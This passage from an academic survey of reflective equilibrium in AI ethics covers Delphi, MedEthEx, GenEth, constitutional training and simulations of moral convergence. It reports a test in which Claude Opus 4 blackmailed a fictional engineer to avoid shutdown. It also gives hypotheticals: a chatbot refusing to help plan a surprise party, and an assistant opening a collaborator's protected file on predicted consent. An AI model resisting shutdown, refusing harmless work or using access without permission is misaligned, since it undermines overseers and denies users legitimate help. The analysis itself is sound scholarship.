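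Freedman and colleagues apply another top-down constraint before the program ranks anyone, by controlling which facts it receives. Most of their participants did not think that race should affect who gets a kidney. The patient descriptions do not mention race, so the program cannot learn to use it directly. The researchers acknowledge that subtler bias can still enter through the remaining features. For example, if one racial group has higher rates of some illness, a program that gives lower priority to people with that illness will disadvantage that group.

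The team do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. Their participants were online workers who may not represent the public and had no expert advice on questions such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission. A real system would need to involve patients, donors and medical staff, and allow more than two values for age.

### Deciding when a simple rule is enough

Delphi-Hybrid goes through the same steps for an ignored phone call as for a genocide. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that an AI system should choose how much effort a decision deserves. Their starting point is contractualism, the view that people with different values should act on terms they would all agree to under fair conditions. Working out those terms for every decision would take far too long, so they recommend approximations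 that differ in cost:

- **Actual bargaining** brings the affected people, or their representatives, together to negotiate, as a legislature or citizens' assembly does.
- **Virtual bargaining** has the system simulate what the affected people would agree to.
- **Universalization** has it imagine everyone acting on a proposed rule, much as Gert does to judge exceptions.
- **Stored rules and precedents** let it reuse the results of earlier bargains.

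In one version of their proposal, the system picks the method *m* with the highest expected value of

Δ*u*₁ × Δ*u*₂ × … × Δ*u*ₙ − *C*(*m*)

Here Δ*u*ᵢ is how much person *i* gains from the method's outcome, compared with no cooperation, and *C*(*m*) is the cost of using the method. The product comes from the economist John Nash's theory of bargaining. It is zero if anyone gains nothing, so it favours outcomes that benefit everybody. It works only for outcomes in which nobody loses, because two losses would multiply to a positive number.

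Suppose an AI assistant's user needs a protected file that belongs to a research collaborator who can't be reached. Following the rule "never open someone's file without permission" takes 1 unit of effort, and simulating a negotiation takes 10. If opening the file would let them both meet a shared deadline, the user gains 4 and the collaborator gains 5, for a product of 20. If only the user would benefit, the simulated negotiation also leaves the file closed, and the product is 0. Let *q* be the probability that both would benefit. The expected value is 20*q* − 10 for the simulation and −1 for the rule, so the simulation is worthwhile when *q* is above 0.45.

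This calculation depends on the units. If we measure both people's gains in units twice as large, the gains become 2 and 2.5 and their product falls to 5. The simulation is then never worth running, though the situation is the same. Nash's theory avoids this problem when it only ranks outcomes, because changing the units doesn't change the ranking. The problem arises when we subtract a cost from the product. A developer would have to fix a common scale for gains and costs, which is itself a moral decision about how much computing a person's interests justify.

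Levine and colleagues did not use this formula in their experiment. They wrote 240 cases in which an AI agent has to decide whether to break a rule. In 120 easy cases, only the rule-breaker would benefit, so following the rule and simulating a negotiation lead to the same answer. In the 120 hard cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved, including the person it normally protects. They gave four language models four kinds of instructions:

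| Instructions | Text generated | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without further guidance | Very little | High on easy cases, lower on hard ones |
| Identify and apply the relevant rules | Little | High on easy cases, low on hard ones |
| Simulate a negotiation | The most | Nearly perfect on both |
| Choose between rules and negotiation | Between the two | High on easy cases, in between on hard ones |

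With the last set of instructions, the models considered how unusual the situation was and how much was at stake. They mostly applied rules to the easy cases and simulated a negotiation more often for the hard ones. The instructions helped the smallest model most.

This shows that models can adjust their effort to the difficulty of a case. It is much weaker evidence that simulated negotiation leads to the right moral answer. The researchers defined the correct answers as those an ideal negotiation would produce, so the models that simulated a negotiation were using the same method that defined the correct answers. Someone who believes that people's files are off limits, even when opening them would help the owner, would mark many of the hard cases differently. Half of the cases were also designed to be hard. The proportion is probably much smaller in ordinary use, which would make simulating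 a negotiation for every case even more wasteful.

A similar choice could help Delphi-Hybrid keep its gains on charged queries without losing accuracy on ordinary ones. The program could query Delphi with the original phrase and one paraphrase, and run the remaining steps only if the answers differed, as they do in the first genocide example. This check would miss cases where Delphi gives the same wrong answer to both, so the program would also need a list of subjects, such as killing, that always trigger the full procedure.

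Treating rules as stored agreements also gives an AI system a way to interpret them. Levine and colleagues imagine a town that bans noise after 10 p.m., where every affected neighbour has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve. A police officer unaware of the agreement would reasonably stop the party. An AI system with information about the agreement and the ban's purpose, which is to protect the neighbours, could justify an exception.

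The locked file is a harder case than the party because the neighbours have agreed and the collaborator has not. The assistant is only predicting consent, and it may predict badly for people whose views are rare in its training data. Its user also has an interest in the answer. Levine and colleagues consider real negotiation especially important in new situations that affect many people, but do not say exactly when a system should go back to the people involved. For smaller decisions, an assistant could report each exception to the person it affects and record whether they object. This would give developers evidence about how often its predictions of consent are wrong.

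## Letting judgments and principles revise each other

If people keep objecting to the exceptions an AI assistant makes, the rule may be wrong. With a fixed constraint, developers correct every judgment that conflicts with it and never treat the conflict as evidence against the constraint. In reflective equilibrium, either the judgment or the principle can be revised, as in the case of the sister's white lie.

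Most of the systems described so far let only one side move:

| System | What happens to judgments | What happens to principles |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi+ | Annotators' corrections change them | There are none in the system |
| Constitutional AI | Training changes answers to fit the text | They stay fixed |
| Delphi-Hybrid | The program drops some verdicts on each query | The rules stay fixed |
| Kidney exchange with survey weights | People's choices stay as given | The rule of saving the most patients stays fixed |
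| Internal Coherence Maximization | The search changes the model's labels | There are none in the system |
| The formal model by Beisbart and colleagues | The agent revises them | The agent revises them |

Delphi-Hybrid does not revise its rules. Its program sometimes drops a verdict that came from "do not kill", but the rule is unchanged for the next query. Revising the rule would also change the verdicts on similar cases. Only the formal model allows both judgments and principles to be revised, and it works on a handful of sentences that someone has chosen in advance.

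### Formalizing a principle and evaluating the results

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Computational ethics*, propose a version of reflective equilibrium for teams of researchers. In the "formalize" stage, the researchers express a moral principle as logic, a formula or code, and measure the moral intuitions of representative samples of experts and the public. In the "evaluate" stage, they run the principle on test cases, including edge cases, real cases and simulations, and compare the results with those intuitions. If the results and intuitions conflict, the researchers revise either the principle or the intuitions and start again.

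The main example is a program that gives kidneys to patients in the best general health. The rule seems reasonable and doesn't mention money, but it may put poorer patients at a disadvantage because poverty often leaves them with more illnesses.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose 100 richer and 100 poorer patients need a kidney, and 80 kidneys are available. Another illness affects 30 of the richer patients and 60 of the poorer ones, which leaves 70 richer and 40 poorer patients without it. If the program picks at random among these 110, about 51 kidneys go to richer patients and 29 to poorer ones.

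The researchers might then revise the principle to count only illnesses that shorten the life of a transplanted kidney. If half of the illnesses in each group do so, 85 richer and 70 poorer patients qualify, and the split becomes about 44 to 36. Some people will find the remaining gap unfair and want another revision. Others may accept it because the kidneys last longer, and so change their judgment instead of the principle.

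This problem is visible only in a pattern across many patients, so a survey of pairwise choices, like the one Freedman and colleagues used, cannot supply the judgment that corrects the principle. Awad and colleagues therefore want evaluation to continue after a system is in use. They also warn that fixing one inconsistency can create others, and that a program that once worked well may go wrong as its environment changes.

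Comparing judgments with principles can reveal a conflict but doesn't determine which should give way. A German commission on self-driving cars, set up in 2016, prohibited using victims' ages to decide whom to save, but surveys found that the public was typically willing to spare the young over the old. Always letting popular judgments correct principles would mean dropping the prohibition, while never letting them do so would leave little reason to ask the public.

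Awad and colleagues suggest looking at why people disagree. For example, most people don't know how painful and inconvenient kidney dialysis is, and learning about it might bring their views on transplants closer to those of experts. A judgment that people still hold after learning the facts is a stronger reason to revise a principle than one that changes, though prejudices can persist too. The framework leaves open who should make the final decision.

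### Learning a principle from cases

In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) start with experts' judgments and have a program derive a principle from them. The program, MedEthEx, advises a health worker on whether to accept a patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind.

Three duties matter here: preventing harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. An ethicist scores how far each option satisfies or violates each duty, on a scale from −2 to 2. The program then subtracts the scores of the worse option from those of the better one. Here *h*, *g* and *a* are the differences for harm, good and autonomy in the four training cases:

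| What the patient refuses, and why | Better option | *h* | *g* | *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, because of long-standing religious beliefs | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Medication that would only ease some symptoms, because of false rumours about its safety | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
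| Simple surgery that could greatly improve his life, probably because of depression | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

The program looks for conditions that every better option meets and no worse option does. It found that one option is preferable to the other if at least one of these holds:

- *a* ≥ 3
- *h* ≥ −1, *g* ≥ −3 and *a* ≥ −1
- *h* ≥ 1 and *a* ≥ −2
- *g* ≥ 3 and *a* ≥ −2

Under this principle, the worker should try again only if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to some harm or the loss of a large benefit. The principle also gives an answer in the other 14 of the 18 possible cases. Anderson and colleagues found the principle plausible and took it as support for Rawls's method.

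Some of the conditions, such as the second, cover combinations of scores that no training case had, because no known case counted against them. If ethicists later reject the program's answer for one of these combinations, the program narrows the condition to fit the new verdict.

The program never revises a verdict, however, and at least one of the four is doubtful. In the second case, the ethicist would let a patient go without useful medication because of a false rumour. Many people would expect the health worker to spend a minute correcting it. If the ethicist had agreed with them, the principle would have to support trying again for smaller benefits too. MedEthEx keeps the judgments fixed and changes only the principle, which is the reverse of constitutional training. The team lowered the risk of wrong verdicts by using cases on which ethicists agree, but ethicists can share an error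 just as crowdworkers can.

### What a counterexample does

A later program can also change how it describes the cases. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, illustrate it with a car that must decide when to take control from its driver. The program begins with no moral features at all, and an ethicist supplies them as the cases require:

1. A driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. The ethicist judges that the car should not take over, and the program learns to respect the driver's autonomy.
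2. A driver drifts in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. The ethicist judges that the car should take over. The principle gives the wrong answer, so the program adds an alternative condition about staying in the lane.
3. A driver is speeding to take a passenger to hospital. The ethicist judges that the car should not take over and adds two features, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people. The principle already gives the right answer, so it stays the same.
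4. A bale of hay lies ahead, and the vehicle behind will hit the car if it brakes suddenly. The driver starts to brake. The ethicist judges that the car should take over, and widens the scales for harm and collisions from between −1 and 1 to between −2 and 2. The program adds a condition about preventing collisions.

Sometimes two cases have the same features to the same degree but opposite verdicts, so no principle stated in those features can fit both. GenEth detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to find a feature that only one case has or a difference in degree that the scale was too coarse to show. Suppose an ethicist thinks the worker should accept the refusal based on a rumour but try again when a patient has merely misread a label. If both cases have the same scores, the missing feature may be how easily the worker can correct the mistake.

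This procedure assumes that both verdicts are right, which makes it easy to keep a bad one. Almost any two cases differ in some way, so an ethicist who gave a poor patient's claim less weight could remove the contradiction by adding wealth as a feature. The program would then learn a principle that discriminates against the poor. To prevent this, someone must ask whether there is an independent reason to think the new feature matters. GenEth lets the ethicist edit or delete a case, but it doesn't revise verdicts on its own.

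Anderson and Anderson tested the program's principles in four areas, including assisted driving and search and rescue. Five ethicists each answered 28 questions, and 123 of their 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. There was no question on which most of them disagreed with it. But 60% of the questions came from the training cases, and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the program every time. Without that ethicist, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers (85%).

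GenEth's principles are short enough to read, and the program can trace each condition to the cases it was derived from. An ethicist who disagrees with a condition therefore knows which verdicts to reconsider. Delphi offers nothing comparable. The drawback of GenEth is that an expert must score every case.

### Extracting written principles from preferences

Language models can do some of this scoring and generalising. Developers already have large collections of paired chatbot answers that record which answer people preferred. In a technique called inverse constitutional AI, a model reads such pairs and proposes written principles that could explain the choices. The developers then keep the principles that best help a model reproduce those choices.

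Suppose the principle that best describes people's preferences is "choose the answer that compliments the user". It reproduces 70% of their choices, but few of those people would endorse it as a standard for good answers. Once they see it in writing, they may withdraw some of their judgments. Developers could also remove the affected pairs before training a reward model on the rest.

Extracting principles from labels does not by itself correct prejudices that the labelers share, and a model may describe such a prejudice in neutral terms, such as a preference for "realistic" answers about homeless people. Checking the individual choices that a principle explains would help catch this. Otherwise, a readable list of principles could make the prejudice look more respectable than it did in the labels.

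### Models that adjust their own judgments

Other researchers have tried to let a model do the adjusting. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, begin with an explanation of why language models contradict themselves. A model learns from many authors, and combining consistent opinions can produce an inconsistent set. Suppose three authors agree that the sister's lie was wrong exactly if deception is wrong and her lie was a deception:

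| | Is deception wrong? | Was the lie a deception? | Was the lie wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Author 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Author 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each author is consistent. Social choice theorists call this a discursive dilemma. Developers could therefore remove every contradictory author from the training data and still get a model that contradicts itself. DebateLab@KIT, the research group behind the work, describes such contradictions as a widely acknowledged shortcoming of language models.

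Betz and Richardson's remedy is a self-training procedure inspired by reflective equilibrium. They report that it reduces logical incoherence, corrects the model's general tendency to be too confident or not confident enough, and lets the model settle on a better set of beliefs. Those are gains in logic and calibration. Changing any one of the three answers in the table's majority view would make it consistent, so consistency doesn't favour condemning the lie over giving up the principle against deception, or the reverse.

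Alizadeh and colleagues ran a more direct test on moral questions, using Internal Coherence Maximization. The gains depended heavily on the kind of question. On everyday moral judgments from ETHICS, accuracy rose from 67% to 96% for Mistral-7B and from 65% to 86% for the smallest Llama model. On questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant, where guessing would get 50%, accuracy rose from 49% to 60% for Mistral-7B and from 52% to 60% for the Llama model.

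Logical consistency probably accounts for only part of this. Alizadeh and colleagues note that earlier methods relying on consistency alone often failed because irrelevant features can satisfy it. A program that accepted every statement containing the word "family" and rejected its reverse would never contradict itself. The method also requires labels to predict one another, which makes such a pattern less likely to be selected, but this works only if the model has already learned the relevant concept. That may be why results improved so much more on everyday morality than on comparisons of pleasure.

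The researchers also used the method to train a chatbot. They generated 4,000 labels, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to label the rest of a set of about 199,000 examples. A final reward model trained on all the labels was 71.3–75.4% accurate on moral judgments, close to the accuracy of one trained on human labels. The chatbot trained with it beat one trained with the human-label reward model 71.7% of the time. These results suggest that developers can sometimes do without new human labels. They don't show that the verdicts became morally better, because accuracy again means agreement with annotators.

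On the human-rights audit, which is closer to an independent standard, the method reduced failures least for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. The method has no written principles to revise in light of the model's judgments, so it changes only the judgments, while MedEthEx changes only the principles.

### Brophy's argument about constitutional training

Brophy argues that current training methods resemble wide reflective equilibrium without fully carrying it out. In his comparison, the raw text a model first learns from corresponds to initial judgments, people's rankings of answers to considered judgments, the model's learned behaviour to moral principles, and the constitution mostly to background theories. Developers then look for conflicts by trying to provoke bad behaviour, and retrain the model.

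In Brophy's account of Constitutional AI, the model can interpret its constitution flexibly, much as a supreme court can, but its judgments cannot change the text. He proposes adding a coherence score that would measure conflicts among the model's judgments, the written principles and established ethical theories. If conflicts persisted, a "dynamic constitutional revision module" would trigger a review of the constitution under human oversight.

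Brophy's comparison overstates how well the constitution serves as a background theory. Daniels required such theories to have independent support, but a company's constitution is a set of instructions the company wrote. Brophy acknowledges this difference. He also accepts that the designers do the reflecting, since a model's outputs are not beliefs and its parameters are not commitments it has endorsed.

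The proposed score has a further problem. Brophy's main example of failed alignment is a test in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The score would detect this behaviour because it conflicts with the constitution. But the conflict is a reason to change the model, and nobody would conclude that the constitution should permit blackmail instead.

A principle needs revision when a model follows it and the result is still wrong. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help plan a surprise party for her father, and it refuses because its constitution forbids helping to deceive people. The refusal fits the principle. If training has also taught the model to judge such help wrong, its judgment fits the principle too, and a measure of coherence between the two will show little conflict. The conflict appears only when someone asks people who did not learn their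 moral judgments from the constitution.

Rawls's seventh condition excludes verdicts that someone reaches by applying a principle, and constitutional training is designed to produce such verdicts. Developers who want two-way revision therefore need separate judgments from users, outside experts or models trained without the constitution. They also need to look for bad answers that follow the rules, because these pass ordinary compliance tests.

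### How companies revise their constitutions

Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 partly answers the criticism Brophy made in May 2025. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to approach ethics without dogma and to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other, which is a fair description of reflective equilibrium. The company expects to revise the document and has asked Claude models for comments. It also accepts that Claude's agreement is weak evidence that the text is right, because training on the text helped produce that agreement.

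Reasoning in this way does not give a model the authority to change the document. Claude can criticise a principle in conversation, but Anthropic decides whether to amend it, just as OpenAI decides on changes to its Model Spec. Stress tests like the one by Zhang and colleagues can supply evidence for such changes by exposing contradictions in the document, but a consistent document could still forbid something harmless, such as a surprise party.

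*Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) proposes that a person and an AI system share a record of moral principles, past judgments and background theories. Either can report a conflict and request an explanation from the other. They discuss what to change, the person makes the final decision, and the system logs the reasons.

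Their example is a negotiation assistant whose user wants a fair deal. A fair deal could divide the total in proportion to contribution, equally, or in proportion to need. If two partners contributed 70 and 30 to a project and their needs are in the ratio 20 to 80, these principles divide 100 units as 70–30, 50–50 and 20–80. A user who began with the first principle might see how little it gives a poorer partner and change it. Or the assistant might point out that every deal he has called fair gave him the larger share, and he might reconsider those judgments.

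Jonker and colleagues keep the final decision with the person because they doubt that AI systems can interpret moral values with enough sensitivity to context. The log would also let an evaluator examine how each change came about, which Scanlon's view of justification requires and the formal model's scores leave out. But the arrangement depends on the person paying attention, and the researchers note that people may lose focus or motivation if they are rarely needed.

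### The case for fixed constraints

Two-way revision is risky if it happens while a model is deciding what to do. A user who wants help with a biological weapon can invent a case in which helping seems right, and a model that revises its principles in response to hard cases may accept that judgment. Suppose that one in 10,000 requests to cross a constraint is justified, and that the model classifies justified and unjustified requests correctly 99% of the time each. Out of 10,000 requests, it would grant about 101, about 100 of them mistakenly. A model with a fixed constraint would refuse all 10,000 and make one mistake.

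The fixed constraint is therefore better unless a wrong refusal does about 100 times as much harm as a wrong exception. For most ordinary rules, such as a ban on late-night noise, a wrong refusal may well do more harm than a wrong exception, and justified exceptions are far more common. For weapons that could kill thousands of people, the comparison strongly favours the fixed constraint. Reflective equilibrium also relies on people noticing and correcting their mistakes, and they may have no chance to do that after a mistake with such weapons.

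Anthropic's constitution applies this reasoning to a short list of "hard constraints", including a ban on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude may find an argument for crossing one of these lines interesting, but it should still refuse. Anthropic accepts that a fixed line will occasionally give the wrong answer because it considers the reliability worth it.

Brophy objects to rigid rules of this kind because he thinks a fixed "governor" over a language model invites superficial compliance and cannot respond to new situations. He would instead give such rules heavy weight but keep them open to revision. His objection is stronger against a long rulebook than against a few narrow bans, which leave most decisions to other principles. A heavily weighted rule is also less secure than it seems, because someone trying to manipulate the model can keep adding considerations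 until they outweigh it.

The two positions are compatible if a constraint binds the model in every conversation but its developers can amend it between versions, after a slower review that no single user controls. Scanlon's condition rules out treating a principle as justified before reflection begins, but developers can forbid a model to break a rule without claiming that the rule is beyond question. They would still have to record the cases in which obeying the rule led to a bad result, because if the model never breaks it, they have no other evidence that the rule is wrong.

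## Checking whether an equilibrium has been reached, and for whom

Developers who revise principles and judgments in turn need a way to tell when the two agree well enough to stop. Five checks can help, though a bad system could pass any of them:

| Check | How to run it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ask about the same act in several wordings and with irrelevant details changed | The verdicts may all be wrong in the same way |
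| Fit | Have someone apply the written principles to new cases, then compare the results with the system's verdicts | The principles may be vague, or the system may have learned its verdicts from them |
| Stability | Add new cases and count the principles and earlier verdicts that have to change | The new cases may resemble the old ones, or the system may ignore objections |
| Distance from the start | Count the initial judgments that changed and examine the reasons | A small distance may mean that prejudices survived |
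| Dependence on the path | Repeat the process from other starting points and in other orders | Every path may share an error |

### Consistency and fit

A consistency check becomes stricter as the evaluator tries more wordings. Suppose a chatbot gives its usual verdict on a white lie 95% of the time and the exceptions are random. Two wordings will get the same verdict 90.5% of the time, but four will all get the same verdict only 81.5% of the time. A consistency score therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports the number of wordings.

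The fit check needs principles that imply definite verdicts. "Lie only when it is appropriate" fits any set of verdicts. Evaluators should also count the cases that the principles leave open. If the principles settle 40 of 100 new cases and the chatbot agrees with them on all 40, the fit looks perfect, but no principle supports the other 60 verdicts. In the formal model by Beisbart and colleagues, this is not a full equilibrium, because the theory must imply every commitment and nothing else.

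Simulated agents often fail to meet that standard. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the model on small topics of six to nine sentences and their negations. They paired 200 random sets of arguments with random initial commitments, for 4,000 combinations. They ran each combination with 36 sets of weights and four versions of the model, for 576,000 setups in all (*Introduction*).

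Two of the versions consider every possible theory or set of commitments at each step, as the original model does. The other two change the agent's attitude to at most one sentence per step. Each kind of search comes with the original squared scores and with unsquared ones. The chapters *Consistency*, *Global Optima and Fixed Points* and *Full RE States* report how many of the distinct fixed points, the states where the process stops, met each standard:

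| Options at each step | Scores | Consistent commitments | Global optimum | Full equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Squared | 73% | 76% | 9% |
| All | Unsquared | 73% | 73% | 23% |
| One change | Squared | 69% | 33% | 5% |
| One change | Unsquared | 82% | 45% | 20% |

Agents that began with consistent commitments rarely ended with contradictions, as at most 5% of the fixed points they reached were inconsistent. Among agents that began with contradictions, between 42% and 64% of the fixed points were consistent.

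The weights explain much of this. With unsquared scores, the process always removed contradictions when account had more weight than faithfulness, and never when it had less. A failed consistency check may therefore mean only that someone set the weights to favour the agent's initial views.

These averages are much lower than the 95% of runs that reached a global optimum in Beisbart and colleagues' own test, which used one topic and one set of weights. Freivogel and Cacean included weights that few people would choose, and they warn against drawing general conclusions about how well the model performs. The effect of topic size is more worrying. With more sentences, a smaller share of the fixed points were full equilibria, and the versions that make one change at a time, which are meant for larger topics, found the global optimum less often. For a topic as large as a chatbot's whole moral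 outlook, nobody could calculate the optimum, so an evaluator could not tell whether revision had reached the best available state or stopped short of it.

### Competence and matching verdicts

A system can match people's verdicts on every test case without responding to the features that make those verdicts correct. To evaluate moral competence, researchers need cases that differ in one feature at a time. If a seller tells a buyer that worn brakes are sound, changing the buyer's name should not affect the verdict. But if the buyer is the mechanic who inspected the brakes, the lie deceives nobody and puts nobody in danger, so the verdict should be milder. A model that condemns every lie about brakes equally harshly gets the original case right but judges the mechanic case too severely.

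A simple score captures this. Let *r* be the share of relevant changes that alter the model's verdict, and *i* the share of irrelevant changes that do. Competence in this sense is

*r* − *i*

A model that always condemns scores 0, because no change affects its verdict. A model that answers at random also scores about 0, because relevant and irrelevant changes affect its verdicts equally often. A model that tracks the relevant features scores close to 1.

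Machidon and colleagues compare reasons, Levine and colleagues use easy and hard cases, and Kutasov and colleagues test conduct. Each approach covers part of moral competence. A fuller evaluation would combine them, because a model might cite the right reason for a verdict but not act on it.

Someone still has to decide which features are relevant. A tester who thinks lying is wrong because it is an attempt to deceive would want the same verdict on the lie to the mechanic, since the seller tried just as hard. Testers with different standards could therefore give the same model very different scores. Reporting the results separately for each standard would show how much the model's apparent competence depends on the tester's moral views.

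### New cases and the distance from the start

An equilibrium that has survived many new cases may be less secure than it seems. If a share *s* of all cases would force a revision, the chance of meeting none of them in *m* random cases is (1 − *s*)^*m*. With *s* at 3% and *m* at 100, that chance is about 5%. So even after a hundred random cases without a revision, up to about 3% of all cases could still force one.

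The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases, but people who use a system in a new setting may bring conflicts that the tests didn't cover. A system that never revises anything will pass the stability check, so evaluators should include some cases that ought to force a change, such as a surprise party that a ban on deception would rule out.

Distance from the initial judgments is harder to score because no single distance is right for everyone. A person who grew up accepting slavery should move a long way, while someone with sound views should hardly move. Freivogel and Cacean give two reasons to care about the distance. Initial commitments may have some credibility of their own, and they also define the topic, so an agent who abandons most of them may have changed the subject.

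The chapter *Extreme Values for Account, Systematicity, and Faithfulness* notes that the formal model's faithfulness score ignores new commitments, so the score measures only part of the distance. The sister could keep all her views about lying, add that every liar deserves prison, and still get a perfect score. An evaluator should count additions separately and look at the reason for each change, since giving up ten judgments after learning new facts is less troubling than giving up one because it was inconvenient.

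### Starting from different judgments

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, simulated pairs of agents to find out whether reflection brings people together. The agents in each pair had the same seven-sentence topic, arguments and weights, but different random commitments. He generated 13,000 topics and looked only at agents who reached a full equilibrium, since disagreement between agents who had not reached one would not count against the method.

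About half of the 26,000 agents could reach a full equilibrium, and 77% of those could reach only one. The other 23% could reach several, because the process chooses at random when options tie. In 2,444 pairs, both agents had exactly one possible result, and that result was the same for both agents in 27% of these pairs.

Complete agreement is a strict test, so Freivogel also measured weaker forms of agreement. He called two sets of commitments compatible if one agent could accept both without contradiction. The share of compatible pairs rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Part of this rise comes from agents removing contradictions from their own commitments, since an agent with contradictory commitments is incompatible with everyone and a full equilibrium contains no contradictions. A sentence-by-sentence measure of similarity avoids this problem and shows a smaller gain, from an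 average of 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Some critics suspect that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. Freivogel tested this on 30 topics by starting from each of the 2,186 possible sets of commitments. In a typical topic, about 870 of these starting points led to a full equilibrium, and they reached only 22 different equilibria, so the method rules out most combinations of views. But in all 30 topics, every sentence was part of some full equilibrium, and so was its negation. The method therefore didn't settle any single question for agents who could start anywhere.

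How often pairs reach the same result also depends on the weights. With the weights that Beisbart and colleagues used in their examples, 34% of pairs did. With much more weight on faithfulness and little on systematicity, 15% did. Freivogel thinks critics underestimate how much the demand for a simple, far-reaching theory promotes agreement. He is probably right, but that demand would promote agreement whether or not the simple theory was correct.

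His agents also never talk to one another. Freivogel expects people who discover that they disagree to treat this as a reason to revise their views further, which could increase agreement or divide them into camps. He expects real topics to produce more varied results than the ones he used, because they are much larger. One detailed application of the method, to the principle that we should take precautions against uncertain harms, involved more than a hundred elements.

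### The order of cases

The path can matter even when people start from the same place. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated ten agents who consider cases one at a time. Each case has five yes-or-no features, so there are 32 possible cases. A rule consists of a central case and a limit on how many features another case can differ in and still fall under it. Some cases come with an intuition about whether they fall under the rule. When the rule and an intuition conflict, an agent can change the central case, change the limit, give up the intuition or postpone the case.

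A smaller example shows how order affects the result. Suppose the sister counts a lie as wrong if it has at least one of three features: someone relies on it, the liar gains from it, or it concerns something serious. She considers two lies:

- **The film.** To make sure a friend does not miss the beginning, someone tells her that it starts ten minutes early. The friend relies on this, but the lie has neither of the other features. The sister has no intuition about it.
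- **The speech.** Her own lie spared her an awkward conversation, so she gained from it, but it has neither of the other features. Her intuition is that it was not wrong.

If she considers the film first, she follows her rule and judges that lie wrong. Her intuition about the speech then conflicts with the rule. Requiring two features instead of one would resolve the conflict, but it would also reverse her verdict on the film, and agents in this model may not reopen a verdict. So she gives up her intuition and condemns both lies. If she considers the speech first, she can change the rule to require two features. The film lie has only one, so she accepts both lies.

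Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the process so that every agent reaches an equilibrium, but the ten agents reached close to ten different equilibria unless they had a lot in common. Starting from the same rule reduced that number more than any other similarity. Even then, the agents came close to a shared equilibrium only when they also resolved conflicts in the same way, ranked the features alike, had intuitions about the same number of cases and considered the cases in the same order. Real people are unlikely to have all of this in common.

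More intuitions led to more disagreement, because each conflict gave the agents another chance to revise their rules differently. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried giving the intuitions a pattern, so that every case that seemed to fall under the rule shared a certain feature. This helped only when few cases came with intuitions, and made no visible difference when more than about 10% did.

They argue that real people would do no better, since the model makes equilibrium easier to reach than it is in life. That argument is good for individual equilibrium but weaker for agreement. The ban on reopening verdicts guarantees that each agent finishes, but it also gives the first cases a permanent influence. The sister could recover from a bad start if she were allowed to return to the film. The count is also strict, because two agents who disagree about one case in 32 are in different equilibria,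 while Freivogel's measure of similarity would record them as agreeing almost completely.

Order affects people too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2015 that the order and framing of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topics reduced the effect. Having philosophers review a model's verdicts therefore does not remove the problem.

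As with Singer's evolutionary claim, a defender of wide equilibrium can treat such findings as a background theory and compensate for them. For example, developers could show the same cases to different reviewers in different orders. Suppose 70% of reviewers approve of an act when they see the cases in one order, and 50% when they see them in the other. Averaging these to 60% would hide the effect of order, so it would be better to mark the judgment as unsettled and give it less weight. Developers can test a system similarly by shuffling the cases it learns from, repeating the training and flagging the verdicts that change.

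### Why this matters for a model with many users

A company usually gives all its users the same model, trained on the same constitution. Its developers began with certain judgments and dealt with problems in a certain order. Freivogel's results suggest that another team could follow the method equally well and reach different verdicts. The company's developers therefore could not defend their model to a user who disagrees just by pointing out that its principles and verdicts fit together, because the other team's would too.

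Baumgaertner and Lassiter found that ten simulated agents reflecting separately rarely reached a common view. A chatbot may have millions of users, so letting them reflect separately and adopting whatever they all conclude is unlikely to produce a shared standard. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities agree largely because their members influence one another. If so, developers who want a shared standard need to have people discuss their views with each other, not only survey them individually. They would also have to watch for pressure to conform, since a group can agree because its most confident members prevailed.

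### Can conflicting equilibria all be justified?

Ronald Dworkin and other critics saw disagreement between equilibria as a threat to the method. If two people follow the method carefully and reach opposite conclusions, it is hard to see how both could be objectively justified, and justification would seem to be relative to the person.

Scanlon replies that being in equilibrium does not guarantee justification, even for a careful and well-informed person. When two people disagree, they should look for where they diverged. They may have started with different judgments, revised them differently or considered different principles. At each point, they can ask who made the better decision and whether to change their own. If both sets of decisions still seem sound, Scanlon accepts that the two views may be equally justified. He calls this pluralism, and judging that two views are equally good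 can be as objective as judging that one is better.

To follow Scanlon's advice, two teams of developers would need records of their decisions. If one team's model classifies the film lie as wrong and the other's does not, the records might show that the only difference was the order of the cases. Neither team would then have a reason to insist on its verdict. Pluralism helps less when people have to act together. Two policies for allocating kidneys may be equally justified, but a hospital can give each kidney to only one patient.

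A single person may also change her mind when no relevant fact has changed, and David Copp objected that the standard of justification then shifts. D. W. Haslett added that several combinations of principles and judgments may fit equally well at the same time. Freivogel's simulations support Haslett's point, since 23% of the agents who could reach a full equilibrium could reach more than one.

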